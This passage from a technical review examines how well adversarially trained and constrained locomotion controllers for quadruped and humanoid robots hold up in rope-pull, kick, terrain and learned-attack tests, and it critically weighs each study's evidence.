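A tug above 50 N is stronger than any the robot met in training, but it isn't necessarily harsher. The simulated adversary could hold 50 N for any length of time, whereas the force of a tug by hand rises and falls. For example, a half-second tug whose force follows half a sine wave with a peak of 70 N delivers an impulse of about 22 N·s, while a steady 50 N push delivers 25 N·s in the same time. A tug of this shape would need a peak of about 79 N to exceed the impulse of the steady push, and none of the gameplay filter's safe runs on the S40 reached that peak.

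The simulated adversary could apply force no more than 10 cm from the body's reference point along either horizontal axis. Nguyen and colleagues say only that they attached the rope to the torso, so some pulls may have acted farther out and twisted the robot more than any simulated force did.

A rope can only pull, and always from the same attachment point, while the adversary could reverse its force and move it across the torso from one time step to the next. The S40 trials therefore cover a narrow part of the range of disturbances in training, at somewhat higher peak forces. They show that the filter works on a real robot under forces of about the size it was trained for, but they are weak evidence about much larger disturbances.

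The uneven ground is a clearer case of an unseen disturbance. The 2 m by 4 m course had a 15° slope along one edge and two mounds of memory foam, 5 cm and 15 cm high. The filter had no camera, so it simulated its matches on flat ground, as in training, while the real robot climbed the foam. The S40 still completed all ten runs without falling.

Half the runs with the other two controllers ended in a fall, so the course was hard enough to be informative. With the gameplay filter, the robot took about two and a half times as long to cross as it did in the walking controller's successful runs. Slow, cautious movement may account for some of the gameplay filter's safety, but the robot still fell five times with the value-based filter, which intervened slightly more often.

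### Stronger pulls on the Go2

The final version of the study adds the Go2. Nguyen and colleagues trained its filter with the same settings as the S40's, except that they changed the robot model and added four inputs that indicate to the networks which feet are touching the ground. They also tested the manufacturer's built-in walking controller.

| Controller | Runs without a fall | Runs without a fall, peak within 50 N | Highest peak in a safe run | Lowest peak in a failed run |
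|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gameplay filter | 8 of 10 | 5 of 5 | 215 N | 104.4 N |
| Manufacturer's controller | 7 of 10 | 5 of 5 | 134.7 N | 94.3 N |
| Handwritten walking controller alone | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | none | 15.3 N |

Some of these pulls were well beyond the training bound. A half-second tug with a peak of 215 N and the same half-sine shape delivers 68 N·s, nearly three times what the adversary could deliver in that time. The filter kept the robot up in three of the five runs that exceeded 50 N. As on the S40, peak force did not determine the outcome, since the two failed runs peaked at around 105 N, more than twice the bound, while the robot stayed up in the run that peaked at 215 N.

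The manufacturer's controller, which had not trained against this adversary, also withstood all forces within 50 N and had only one more failed run than the gameplay filter. On its own, the handwritten controller fell in every run, once with a peak force of just 15.3 N. Adding the filter made it about as robust as a commercial product. This is a real gain for a method that leaves the walking controller unchanged, but it does not show that adversarial training makes a robot harder to topple than good engineering by other means.

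### The strongest pull each policy withstood

In a separate test, Nguyen and colleagues measured the largest force that the S40 withstood under individual policies, without the filter's simulated matches. They pulled the robot from the left and the right, at low rope angles (−6° to 23°) and high ones (29° to 57°). One policy had the same reach-and-avoid objective as the adversarially trained policy but was trained under random forces. Of the study's comparisons, the one between these two policies comes closest to changing only the adversary.

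| Policy | Left, low | Left, high | Right, low | Right, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed standing pose | 151.9 N | 173.7 N | 140.3 N | 142.6 N |
| Learned with an adversary | 100.5 N | 150.3 N | 121.6 N | 121.9 N |
| Learned with an adversary, switching to the standing pose | 87.1 N | 61.1 N | 99.3 N | 59.1 N |
| Handwritten walking controller | 83.2 N | 96.9 N | 82.8 N | 59.0 N |
| Learned with random forces | 46.4 N | 43.0 N | 57.2 N | 72.1 N |

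The policy trained with an adversary withstood 1.7 to 3.5 times as much force as the one trained with random forces. From the left, the randomly trained policy withstood less than the 50 N bound. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the difference to random draws seldom coming near the worst case. The result fits that explanation, but it compares the best performance of only one policy of each kind, so an unlucky training run could also explain the difference.

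The paper states that the adversarially trained policy can withstand 150 N from all directions, but its measurements support that figure only for high pulls from the left. In the other three directions, the maximum was between 100 and 122 N. Some maxima in this test may understate what a policy can withstand, because the robot moved toward the person pulling, who could not build up more force in ten attempts.

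The fixed standing pose, which involves no learning, withstood more force than every other policy in all four directions. A low stance with four feet on the ground is hard to topple. But it does little for a robot caught mid-stride, and the learned policy is meant to bring the robot from mid-stride into that stance. A maximum-force test that rewards standing still doesn't measure this ability. The walking trials measure it better because a tug can come at any point in the stride.

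The fallback that the filter uses combines the learned policy with the standing pose, and it withstood less force than either part did alone. Nguyen and colleagues don't explain why, but switching back and forth between the two at the edge of the target set could be the cause. The range of 59 to 99 N describes the deployed fallback better than 100 to 150 N does.

A robot can also fall under a force smaller than the largest it withstood in this test. The handwritten controller withstood at least 59 N from every direction here, but it fell in one run of the walking trials in which the force never exceeded 41.4 N.

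### A new adversary for each controller

Nguyen and colleagues used simulation to search systematically for the force that each controller handles worst, which people pulling a rope don't do. They froze each controller and trained a new adversary, called a best response, solely to make it fail. They then played 1,000 games between each controller and each adversary, always from the same 1,000 starting states, and recorded the safe rate, which is the share of games without a fall. They also tried forces drawn at random from the range allowed in training.

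| Controller | Safe rate under random forces | Against its own best-response adversary | Against the gameplay filter's best-response adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gameplay filter | 0.84–0.89 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Value-based filter | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.10 |
| Learned policy alone | 0.85–0.88 | 0.37 | 0.17 |
| Handwritten walking controller | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The two filters and the learned policy appear almost equally good under random forces, but the adversary trained against the gameplay filter made the robot fall in 97% of games against that filter. The filter's safe rate against the other three adversaries was between 0.35 and 0.45, so Nguyen and colleagues are too generous when they write that only the adversary trained against their filter exploits it.

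The value-based filter's safe rate of 0.44 against its own adversary overstates its safety. The adversary trained against the gameplay filter reduced that rate to 0.10, so the value-based filter's own adversary had missed much better attacks. Because best-response adversaries are trained imperfectly, the safe rate against one is at best an upper limit on the controller's worst-case safe rate. The gameplay filter's true worst-case rate could be lower than 0.03.

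No controller could have survived from some of the starting states, perhaps, but that can't explain the whole result, because the learned policy alone survived 17% of games against the same adversary and the gameplay filter survived only 3%. The filter may do worse because it leaves the weak walking controller in control until its own simulated adversary wins a match. A different adversary can exploit this by attacking in ways that the simulated one would not.

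Nguyen and colleagues compare the training bound to the rated load of an elevator, which must be safe at every load up to that limit. By that standard, their filter fails in simulation. They acknowledge the underlying problem, that a learned adversary may miss the worst case, and advise against relying on the filter alone where a failure would be catastrophic.

The attacks were run only in simulation, and a person with a rope could not reproduce them because the adversary can change the force and where it acts at every time step. The 5% of tugs that toppled the real S40 are therefore little evidence of how a determined attacker would fare. They are closer to the results under random forces, although the person pulling was presumably trying to topple the robot.

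### MAGICS and later rope tests

Training a policy and an adversary together can go in circles, with each losing its answers to the other's earlier tactics. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *MAGICS*, revised the training algorithm to make it settle. The adversary learns $\tau$ times as fast as the robot's policy, so it stays close to its best reply. With $\theta$ for the parameters of the robot's policy, $\psi$ for those of the adversary, $\alpha$ for the learning rate and $J$ for the objective that they fight over, the updates are

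$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha \nabla_\theta J, \qquad \psi \leftarrow \psi - \tau\alpha \nabla_\psi J$$

The critic's update also includes a term that accounts for how both policies will respond when the critic changes. Wang and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, training converges to a local equilibrium, a point where small changes help neither side. The networks have to start near such a point, however, and a better one may exist elsewhere. Even when the extra term is approximated, each update takes about 1.8 times as much computation as in the ordinary method.

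In simulation, the advantage of MAGICS over the ordinary training method varied by task. On a pendulum, with the same base algorithm as on the real robot, the MAGICS controller won 66.5% of games against the MAGICS adversary, and a controller trained by the ordinary method won 61.3%. The gap was wider on a running robot, where the average reward was 1,444 with MAGICS and 990 with the ordinary method.

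For the hardware test, Wang and colleagues trained two safety policies for the Go2, one with MAGICS and one with ISAACS. Both used the same network architecture and trained for 1.5 million steps against forces of up to 50 N. Each then ran inside a value-based filter while a person tugged the robot from different angles with varying force. The MAGICS policy kept the robot up for the full 25 seconds under a peak force above 120 N, while the ISAACS policy failed under a peak force below 120 N.

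This test meets all four conditions for a direct test, but it gives only weak evidence about which of the two methods is better. Wang and colleagues plot the force over time for each policy but don't report the number of trials, and the person pulling could not apply the same sequence of tugs to both policies.

Chance could have a large effect here, since the Go2 with the gameplay filter had survived a peak force much higher than those in its failed runs. One success above 120 N and one failure below it could come from equally good policies. Both policies had also trained against an adversary, so the comparison is between ways of training with one and cannot show whether an adversary helps at all. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) has since applied *MAGICS* to safety filters for robots facing moving opponents.

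*SAC-Loco* (2025) describes another rope test on the Go2. A person pulls the robot to try to make it fall, and a digital force gauge records the peak force of each pull. The robot normally walks with a compliant policy, which gives way to outside forces by an adjustable amount, and switches to a separate safety policy when a large force threatens its balance. In two examples, the robot turned its head or tail toward the pull as it recovered. This makes sense because the robot is longer than it is wide, so a pull along its body has to tip it over a longer base.

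The same peak force can therefore be a severe test from the side and a mild one from the front. Rope tests would be easier to compare with training if engineers recorded each pull's direction, duration and attachment point as well as its peak force. The dynamometer in the S40 trials already captured force over time, and the simulated adversary's limits are known exactly. Engineers could replay each recorded pull in the simulator and check whether the adversary could have produced an equally severe one.

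## Legged robots tested by hand pushes and rough terrain

Kicking a robot or sending it up a staircase is much quicker than measuring repeated pulls on a rope. These tests show that a policy works outside the simulator, but not whether a kick exceeded the bound used in training.

Three studies that prepare robots for worst-case disturbances rely on tests of this kind, and each includes a different constraint. *Learning H-Infinity Locomotion Control* (Long, Yu and colleagues, 2024) limits how much worse a robot may walk for a given amount of force. *Keep on Going* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) limits how often the adversary may attack. *HWC-Loco* (Lin, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) limits how close the robot may come to losing its balance. Only *HWC-Loco* limits the robot's own state, and it does not train an adversary.

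### A limit on cost per unit of squared force

H-infinity control is a classical way to design controllers that hold up against any disturbance. It compares the size of the error $z$ with the size of the disturbance $w$ behind it, and requires the worst such ratio to stay below a bound:

$$\sup_{w \neq 0}\ \frac{\|z\|^2}{\|w\|^2} < \eta^2$$

Long and colleagues apply this idea to walking. Their adversary, which they call a disturber, reads the simulated robot's state and chooses a force $d$ at every time step. The error becomes a cost $C$, the highest available task reward minus the reward that the robot actually earns. For the Unitree Aliengo, the task reward depends on how closely the robot follows its commanded speed and turning rate. Perfect tracking costs 0, and the cost of a single step cannot exceed 1.5. Multiplying out the ratio, and writing $\eta$ for the bound instead of $\eta^2$,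 gives the requirement

$$\sum_t \mathbb{E}\big[\,C(s_t) - \eta\,\|d(s_t)\|^2\,\big] < 0$$

The constraint therefore allows four times the cost when the force doubles. If $\eta$ allowed a cost of 0.3 under a 50 N force, it would allow 1.2 under 100 N and 2.7 under 150 N. Since 2.7 is more than the highest possible cost, a robot under a 150 N force could ignore its commands completely and still satisfy the constraint.

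A robot that has just taken a kick can hardly meet such a limit at every step. Long and colleagues relax it with a function $V(s)$, an estimate of the cost still to come from state $s$:

$$L(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,\eta\,\|d(s_t)\|^2 - C(s_t) + V(s_t) - V(s_{t+1})\,\big] > 0$$

While the robot recovers, its future cost $V$ falls, so the difference $V(s_t) - V(s_{t+1})$ is positive and loosens the limit to allow a temporary error. When the robot's state worsens, the difference is negative and the limit tightens. Summed over a run, the differences cancel except for the first and last values of $V$. Because $V$ is bounded, the effect of these two values on the average approaches zero as the run gets longer, and the average cost is at most $\eta$ times the average squared force. The argument proves this only for averages, although the paper states it for totals.

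Each training iteration includes four updates:

1. The policy changes so as to increase its usual reward objective plus $\lambda L$, where $\lambda$ is a Lagrange multiplier.
2. The disturber changes so as to increase $C - \eta\|d\|^2$. A larger force pays off only if it does enough extra damage.
3. The multiplier becomes $\lambda - \alpha L$, with a small step size $\alpha$, so it rises whenever the policy violates the constraint.
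4. The bound $\eta$ moves a tenth of the way toward the ratio of cost to squared force in the latest batch of simulated runs.

The last update makes the constraint much weaker than it first appears, because engineers don't set the bound in advance. The bound follows the policy's own recent performance and loosens when that performance gets worse. The proof also covers only one given disturber, not a different or better attack.

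The constraint also doesn't cover falls or overloaded motors. The reward instead penalizes violations of the limits on joint angle, speed and torque. The simulated Aliengo loses 5 points for a step in which it exceeds the torque limit and earns 1 for tracking the commanded speed perfectly. The study has a trained adversary and, formally, a constraint, but the constraint applies to walking performance rather than safety.

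### Training without the constraint

Long and colleagues trained four policies on simulated stairs, slopes and uneven blocks, with forces of up to 100 N. One policy had both the disturber and the H-infinity constraint, one only the disturber, one only the constraint, and one neither. For the two policies trained without the disturber, the simulator applied random forces whose maximum rose steadily from 0 to 100 N.

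They then commanded each robot to walk at 1 m/s under constantly changing random forces of up to 100 N. The policy with a disturber but no constraint failed immediately on every terrain. The full method matched the policy with neither a disturber nor a constraint on slopes and beat it on stairs and blocks, even though that policy had trained on the forces used in the test.

Plain adversarial training probably failed for two reasons combined. The policy and the disturber may have kept adapting to each other without making progress, and a disturber that can use 100 N from the start overwhelms an untrained robot. A side experiment supports the second explanation. Training also collapsed when random forces could reach 100 N from the start, and raising the maximum gradually prevented the collapse.

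Penalizing the disturber for squared force favors small pushes early in training, when they are enough to topple the robot and larger ones would increase the penalty without doing more damage. As the robot improves, larger pushes become worth the penalty. However, Long and colleagues describe removing only the loss term for the constraint, so the disturber in the failed run may still have been penalized for its force. Plain adversarial training doesn't always collapse, either, since the Spirit S40's fallback policy learned to resist an adversary with no force penalty.

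### Stronger pushes in simulation and kicks on real robots

In simulation, Long and colleagues tested the policies with stronger pushes than the disturber could apply in training. Every four seconds, they pushed the robot's trunk in a random direction with 150 N for half a second. This delivers an impulse of 75 N·s, compared with the disturber's maximum of 50 N·s over the same time. The full method returned to the commanded speed more accurately than the other policies, especially on stairs and blocks. They published speed curves averaged over 32 runs, but no count of falls.

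They also trained a new disturber against each frozen policy, as a best-response adversary. The full method withstood many attacks, while the other three policies failed at the first. But the new disturbers trained for only 500 epochs, a tenth as long as the policies, and longer training might have found better attacks.

In a harder task, the robot walked on its hind legs, and the measure was how often it fell. Training forces stayed below 50 N, while the test pushes were between 100 and 150 N and lasted a fifth of a second. The policy trained with the disturber fell much less often than the one trained with random forces, whether the pushes came along the robot's length or from the side. This is good evidence of robustness to pushes at least twice as hard as those in training, but only in simulation. *Taming the Adversary*, which presents a 2026 method also built on a ratio of cost to disturbance,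 also tests beyond the training bound in simulation, with forces up to 2.4 times the training maximum in one task.

Long and colleagues report much less about their hardware tests. An Aliengo climbed stairs and high platforms, crossed slopes and greasy surfaces, and stayed up when people kicked it or pulled its trunk and legs. A Unitree A1 stayed on its hind legs when people pushed it and when heavy objects hit it. Videos show these tests, but the paper doesn't give the forces, the number of attempts or falls, or results for any other policy in the same tests.

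The pulls on the legs probably acted at a point where the simulated robots had not been disturbed, because the disturber chose a single force that seems to have acted on the trunk. The collisions were arguably a new type of disturbance. The real robots therefore survived at least a few disturbances that were not in the simulator. It is unknown how often they would survive them, or whether training against the disturber made the difference. On simulated slopes, the policy trained on random forces handled 0 to 100 N about as well as the policy trained against the disturber, so a moderate kick may not reveal a difference between them.

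### An adversary that pays for every attack

Zhang and colleagues worked with the Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints, and their adversary does not push it. It falsifies the robot's sensor readings and its map of the terrain, alters the policy's actions, and changes the strength of the joint controllers and motors. At each time step it also sets a switch $b_t$ to 1 to attack or to 0 to leave the robot alone. The attack budget $N_a$ limits the number of attacks in a run:

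$$\sum_t b_t \le N_a$$

An early version of the study calls these critical adversarial attacks, because the adversary must save them for when the robot is most vulnerable. Training enforces the budget indirectly, by subtracting a fixed penalty $\lambda$ from the adversary's reward for every attack. The adversary earns reward when the robot falls, tilts, rotates quickly or moves up and down. With a penalty of 0.1, an attack is worth making only if it raises the adversary's expected reward, before the penalty, by more than 0.1.

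With this penalty, the adversary learns when to attack as well as how. It did not attack the simulated robot on flat ground, but a few attacks just before the robot stepped onto stairs were enough to make it fall. The share of steps under attack rose with the difficulty of the terrain and was higher for dancing than for walking.

Raising the adversary's penalty for attacking from 0.001 to 0.1 reduced the number of attacks and produced a better policy, probably because the remaining attacks hit real weaknesses. Raising it to 10 left too few attacks to learn from. An adversary that attacked at every step drove the robot into states that seldom occur in ordinary walking, and the resulting policies walked worse in undisturbed simulation than a policy trained with domain randomization.

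Training alternates between the robot's policy and the adversary, as in the 2017 method of Pinto and colleagues. The policy has already been trained to walk before this begins, which may explain why this adversary did not ruin training as the plain one did in the H-infinity experiments. The adversary maximizes its own reward for destabilizing the robot while also lowering the robot's expected reward, so the game is not exactly zero-sum.

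Here, "constrained" refers to a limit on the adversary. The robot has no stated limit on its joints, torque or posture, only reward terms that discourage excesses. Tightening the adversary's limit does not by itself make the robot safer, and it can make training less useful, as happened with the highest penalty.

The comparison with domain randomization is unusually fair because the random disturbances covered the same quantities and ranges as the attacks. In simulation under random disturbances, policies trained with domain randomization succeeded in 94.4% of runs and adversarially trained policies in 97.4%. Under learned attacks, the success rates were 0% and 95.7%, respectively. The 95.7% may overstate the robustness of the adversarially trained policies, since they were trained against the same kind of adversary.

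### Terrain trials and a dance on the G1

Zhang and colleagues ran two policies on the real G1, 20 times each on five kinds of terrain. Both policies used a laser scanner to map the ground.

| Terrain | Trained with domain randomization | Trained with the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Slopes | 55% | 90% |
| Stairs | 45% | 85% |
| Gravel | 70% | 90% |
| Sand | 70% | 90% |
| Grass | 80% | 95% |

The adversarially trained robot completed 90 of 100 attempts and the other robot completed 64, a gap that chance alone is unlikely to explain. The study's headline improvement of 40% is relative to those 64 successes, and the absolute difference is 26 percentage points.

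A later version of the study reports nearly the same success rates from 50 trials per terrain. Half of these rates are odd-numbered percentages, such as 47% on stairs, but 50 pass-or-fail trials can produce only even ones. The figures from 20 trials do not have this problem, so they are safer to use.

The adversarially trained robot tripped and slipped less on stairs and slopes. The other robot often fell at thin ridges where two pieces of terrain met, which its map tended to miss. The policy samples the map at 121 points within a square meter, or about every 10 cm if the points form a regular grid, so a narrow ridge can lie between them. The adversary had falsified this map during training, so the map errors at real ridges resembled the simulated attacks. Domain randomization had also disturbed the map, but it didn't target the moments when an error would do the most damage.

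The gains were largest on stairs and slopes, which the simulated tests also included. Those tests did not include gravel, sand or grass, which are therefore better candidates for unseen disturbances if training used the same terrains as the tests. Training against the adversary still improved results on them by 15 to 20 points, though the randomized policy already did better there, which left less room for improvement.

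In another test, each of two policies made the robot imitate a recorded dance. The policy trained with the adversary completed all 48 seconds, while the randomized policy accumulated errors and lost its balance after 26 seconds. The later version reports that the first completed 120 seconds and the second lost its balance after 65, exactly the same fraction of the dance. The two results may describe one run on different time scales, so counting them as independent would be unwise. A long dance is demanding, but the only outside disturbance in it is the mismatch between the simulator and the real robot.

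The study doesn't report anyone pushing the G1 in these tests. It meets the criteria for a trained adversary and real hardware, and arguably for an unseen disturbance, because the robot was tested on loose ground. It lacks an explicit constraint on the robot. Its main strength is that it compares learned and random disturbances of the same size on hardware and reports counts, which the H-infinity study does not do.

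### A balance constraint without a trained adversary

Lin and colleagues control a humanoid with three policies. A goal-tracking policy follows speed commands and moves like a human, a recovery policy serves as the fallback and regains balance, and a planner chooses between them. The planner resembles a safety filter, but it uses a reward that penalizes falls and frequent switching to learn when to switch. It does not simulate an attack before deciding.

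On paper, the recovery policy has both a worst case and an explicit constraint. Leaving out the term for human-like motion, its objective is

$$\max_\pi\ \min_{P}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[\phi] \ge \epsilon$$

Here $P$ ranges over possible physics, $r_t$ is the task reward, $\gamma$ discounts the future and $\phi$ measures balance through the zero-moment point. This is the point on the ground where the reaction force on the feet has no horizontal moment. If it leaves the area under the feet, the robot begins to topple. For a center of mass at horizontal position $p$ and height $h$, with gravity $g$, it lies at

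$$p_{\text{ZMP}} = p - \frac{h}{g}\,\ddot{p}$$

When a robot whose center of mass is 0.8 m high accelerates forward at 1 m/s², its zero-moment point moves back by 8 cm. Lin and colleagues define $\phi$ as the distance between the zero-moment point and the center of the support area. As printed, the constraint requires this distance to be large, but the robot needs it to be small to balance, so the inequality sign is presumably a mistake.

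In practice, training samples disturbances at random instead of finding the worst case. Once a second, the simulator applies new forces and torques to every part of the robot, up to 200 N and 200 N·m along each axis. It also adds strong noise to the sensors and joint controllers, and later in training it changes the speed command five times a second. Lin and colleagues call these commands malicious, although no adversary chooses them. They suggest using disturbances from adversarial policies as a future improvement.

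It is also unclear where training applies the balance constraint, which the problem formulation places on the robot's state. The listed rewards cover tracking, posture, energy and safety but include no term for the zero-moment point, which the policies instead receive as an estimated input. The safety terms that the paper spells out are penalties in the reward, including fixed ones for joint position limits and collisions.

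In simulation, the recovery policy raised success rates. Under half-second disturbances, the robot succeeded in 76% of runs with the full system and 61% with the goal-tracking policy alone. With up to 10 kg added to the upper body, the rates were 70% and 61%. Training had added at most 5 kg to the base, so the robot had not trained with the heavier loads. On stairs at high speed, the rates were 84% and 73%. The accompanying text describes a fall to around 60%, but that figure is for an older method that also lacked the training in human-like motion.

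The real robot, a humanoid with 19 joints, climbed 15 cm stairs and 20° slopes and recovered from pushes, pulls and kicks indoors and outdoors. Lin and colleagues plot how the planner switched policies as the body tilted, which at least confirms that the recovery policy was active during the disturbances. They do not report the forces, the number of trials or how another controller performed. Many hand pushes would fall within the 200 N range used in training, so these tests don't establish that the disturbances were unseen in training.

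### Other uses of "adversarial" and "constrained"

An adversary can also be part of the robot. *Adversarial Locomotion and Motion Imitation for Humanoid Policy Learning* trains the upper and lower halves of a humanoid against each other in turn. The legs have to follow speed commands while the upper body makes this harder. A training schedule limits the difficulty of the upper body's movements, so the limit is again on the adversary. The method has run on a real robot. The disturbance can be no stronger than the robot's own movements, so a push from outside would be different in kind from anything the adversary did.

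In *ADP* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026), the adversary is a discriminator, a network that learns to distinguish the simulated robot's motion from reference trajectories. It does not disturb the robot. The policy earns reward for motion that the discriminator cannot distinguish from the references. Physical constraints, such as limits on friction and contact force, apply to the optimizer that generates the reference trajectories and affect the policy only through a term in its reward. Lee and colleagues state that resembling the references does not guarantee that every movement is physically feasible.

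In simulation, Lee and colleagues abruptly changed the G1's velocity by 3 m/s. The robot survived 91.4% of these pushes, compared with 73.4% for a method that imitates joint movements. They report that the largest impulse with at least 80% survival rose by 16.7%, from 99 to 115.5 N·s. The test increased the push in steps of 0.5 m/s, and this difference is exactly one step, so the true improvement could be noticeably smaller or larger. A video shows both methods side by side on the real G1 as it is pushed by hand. Lee and colleagues present the video as a qualitative demonstration and draw no numbers from it.

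*Smoothness as a Constraint for Stable Humanoid Locomotion* (2026) uses "constraint" in the sense closest to a limit on the robot, and it limits upper-body motion more tightly than leg motion. On a real G1, its policy's average upper-body joint acceleration was less than half that of a policy with smoothness in its reward. The robot walked on carpet, grass, gravel and slopes, but the method has no adversary. *ADAPT* (2026) also has no adversary, although its test on a real G1 included a 4 kg load known to be outside its training conditions.

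## Learned attacks run on a real quadruped before and after retraining

Engineers can feed a robot false sensor readings and awkward commands through its software, whereas nobody can time a kick or a rope pull as a simulated adversary would. In *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used the software method to run a learned attack on a real ANYmal. They then retrained the robot's policy and tried to make it fall again with a new attack.

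Team CERBERUS had already used the policy in winning the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, an underground robotics contest, and the policy rarely failed in the real world. Its training had used domain randomization but no adversary.

The adversary is a separate neural network that reads the same inputs as the walking policy. Fifty times a second, it can interfere through three channels:

| Channel | Largest interference | Used on the real robot |
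|---|---|---|
| Speed command | 0.5 m/s forward or sideways, 0.5 rad/s turning | Yes |
| Orientation reading | 3° error in roll, pitch and yaw | Yes |
| Force on the feet | 15 N along each axis | No |

The foot forces imitate stumbling and slipping, and 15 N is only about the weight of a 1.5 kg load. Shi and colleagues left these forces out of the hardware attack because they could not reproduce them accurately on the robot.

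### Rewarding the adversary for falls

In the 2017 method of Pinto and colleagues, the adversary earns the negative of the robot's reward. Shi and colleagues instead reward their adversary for making the robot fail, which means falling over or hitting something with its body. With $\theta$ for the adversary's parameters, $\theta^i$ for the weights of its $i$-th layer and $\gamma$ for the discount on the future, the objective is

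$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\big(-\mathbb{1}_{\text{alive}} + r_t^{\text{aux}}\big)\Big] - \lambda \prod_i \|\theta^i\|_\infty$$

The first term costs the adversary one point for every time step that the robot survives. The last term keeps the attack smooth. In between, $r_t^{\text{aux}}$ guides the adversary toward a fall before it has ever caused one:

$$r_t^{\text{aux}} = c_1\, g_z + c_2\,(\omega_x^2 + \omega_y^2) + c_3 \sum_j \max\!\left(0,\ \frac{|\tau_j|}{\tau_{\lim,j}} - 1\right)$$

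Here $g_z$ rises from −1 to 1 as the robot tips over, $\omega_x$ and $\omega_y$ are its body's roll and pitch rates, and the sum measures how far the joint torques $\tau_j$ exceed their limits. Shi and colleagues set $c_3$ to 5 for attacks meant to cause falls, so a joint 20% above its torque limit adds one point per step to the adversary's reward, which cancels the penalty for the robot's survival.

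Shi and colleagues also trained an adversary on the negative of the walking reward. It never made the simulated robot fall, but it did make the robot follow its commands badly and use more torque. They explain that a fall brings a reward of 0, while a robot that walks badly keeps collecting penalties. If the penalty for bad walking is 0.2 points per step, an adversary that keeps the robot staggering for 500 steps gets 100 points, and one that topples it immediately gets none.

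The survival penalty was essential, since an adversary trained without it also failed to cause a fall. Presumably the adversary could collect enough reward by tilting and shaking a robot that stayed on its feet. The guiding terms mainly sped up training, which converged after 240 iterations with all of them, 650 without the terms for tilting and shaking, and 720 without the torque term. The robot fell in all three cases.

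An adversary trained to lower a robot's reward can still cause falls if walking earns enough. In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning in Robotics via Adaptive Gradient-Masked Adversarial Attacks*, Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025) rewarded a simulated ANYmal for forward speed, minus a small penalty on torque. Without attacks, it earned almost one point per step on flat ground, so it would lose a lot of reward by falling. Their adversary falsified the sensor readings to lower this reward, and the robot fell in 4 of 10 runs on flat ground, 3 of 10 on hills and 3 of 10 among obstacles. The adversaries in the two studies attacked different inputs, so the sign of the reward may not be the only reason the results differ. Still, an adversary could fail to topple an unstable robot because of how the engineers wrote the reward.

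In an earlier paper, *Adversarial joint attacks on legged robots* (2022), Otomo, Kera and Kawamoto searched for a fixed change to each joint's torque that would lower the reward of two simulated walkers. Changes of up to 30% greatly reduced the four-legged walker's reward, but even changes of up to 50% had no visible effect on the humanoid. They suggest, among other explanations, that the humanoid learned to avoid falling because it fell so often in training. They did not test a real robot, and Shi and colleagues consider extreme torque faults uncommon in practice.

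### Keeping the attack close to real sensor error

Without a limit on how fast its outputs can change, a learned adversary tends to jump between its largest positive and negative values. A real orientation estimate drifts more gradually, so a fall under such an attack would reveal little about ordinary use. Shi and colleagues therefore let each output change by at most a tenth of its maximum per time step, so an orientation error needs at least 0.4 seconds to swing from −3° to 3°.

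The smoothing term in the objective adds a softer restriction, so that similar robot states lead to similar attacks. It penalizes an upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant, the most the output can change per unit of change in the input. The bound is the product of one number per layer, so a network with three layers whose numbers are 2, 3 and 4 has a bound of 24. If no input to that network changes by more than 0.01, no output can change by more than 0.24.

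Shi and colleagues based the 3° limit on a measurement. They compared ANYmal's own orientation estimate with motion-capture data while the robot walked on flat indoor ground, and the error peaked at almost 3°. They expect larger errors on slippery or uneven ground. They ignored joint-sensor errors, which are negligible in modern hardware.

The attack resembles real error in size and smoothness, but not in timing. In ordinary use, estimation errors aren't timed to the robot's stride, and users don't coordinate their commands with those errors.

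### A fall at 3° and none at 2°

For the hardware test, Shi and colleagues trained an adversary that used only commands and orientation errors. They ran it on the simulated robot and the real one, both on flat ground, then scaled down the orientation errors to find the smallest range that still caused a fall. Both robots lost their balance with errors of up to 3°, but neither did with errors of up to 2°. To protect the real robot, an early stop ended the attack before the robot hit the ground, so the hardware test showed only the start of a fall.

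A single failure on the real robot is enough to establish that the weakness belongs to the policy and isn't a quirk of the simulator. It also shows that an adversary trained entirely in simulation can make a field-tested policy fail on hardware, using errors no larger than those the robot's estimator already makes.

The match between the simulated and real thresholds is weaker evidence, because the results would look the same if the simulated threshold were 2.1° and the real one 2.9°. Shi and colleagues also don't report how many times they ran each test. If the real robot had an even chance of falling at either setting, one trial at each would produce the observed pattern a quarter of the time.

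The 2° figure also applies to only one attack, because it comes from shrinking the errors of an adversary trained with a 3° limit. An adversary trained with a 2° limit might have found another way to topple the robot.

The 3° figure is also not a general limit on the orientation error ANYmal can tolerate. In a separate comparison, Shi and colleagues trained adversaries on each channel alone, and none could make the robot fall, but adversaries using any two channels together could. They call the risk of such failures in operation non-negligible, but a failure requires a bad reading and a bad command at the right moments, which is consistent with the policy's good record in the field.

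The flat floor probably made the test easier for the robot. On simulated stairs, an adversary with access to the terrain readings steered the robot toward the edge and turned it, then used the stairs to make it fall. Shi and colleagues kept the real attacks on flat ground for safety, so they measured no threshold on real stairs to compare with a simulated one.

These attacks are also easier to simulate than pushes or slips. Software can apply exactly the same limits on false readings to the simulated and real robots, so the simulation only has to match the robot's response. For a push or slip, it also has to reproduce the contact between the foot and the ground. The agreement at 2° and 3° is therefore much stronger support for simulated attacks on commands and orientation readings than for simulated attacks with forces.

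### Retraining with 5% adversarial episodes

Shi and colleagues next trained an adversary that used all three channels, including the foot forces. They continued training the walking policy from its existing networks, with a 5% chance that a simulated robot would face this adversary instead of random disturbances. They kept the chance low because the adversary topples robots so easily that facing it often could make the policy overcautious.

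The researchers then trained new adversaries against the finished policy, with orientation errors of up to 0.1°, 1°, 2°, 3° and 5°. None made the robot fall in simulation or on hardware. An operator also pushed the robot during the hardware tests, and it still stayed up.

Only the results at 3° and 5° show an improvement, since the original policy also stayed up when its attacker's errors were limited to 2°. The 5° result is the most useful because 5° exceeds the 3° limit of the adversary used in retraining. But the retrained policy didn't fall at any setting, so the tests didn't find the error limit at which it starts to fall on the robot, which could be compared with the limit in the simulator. The simulator and the robot could differ widely above 5°.

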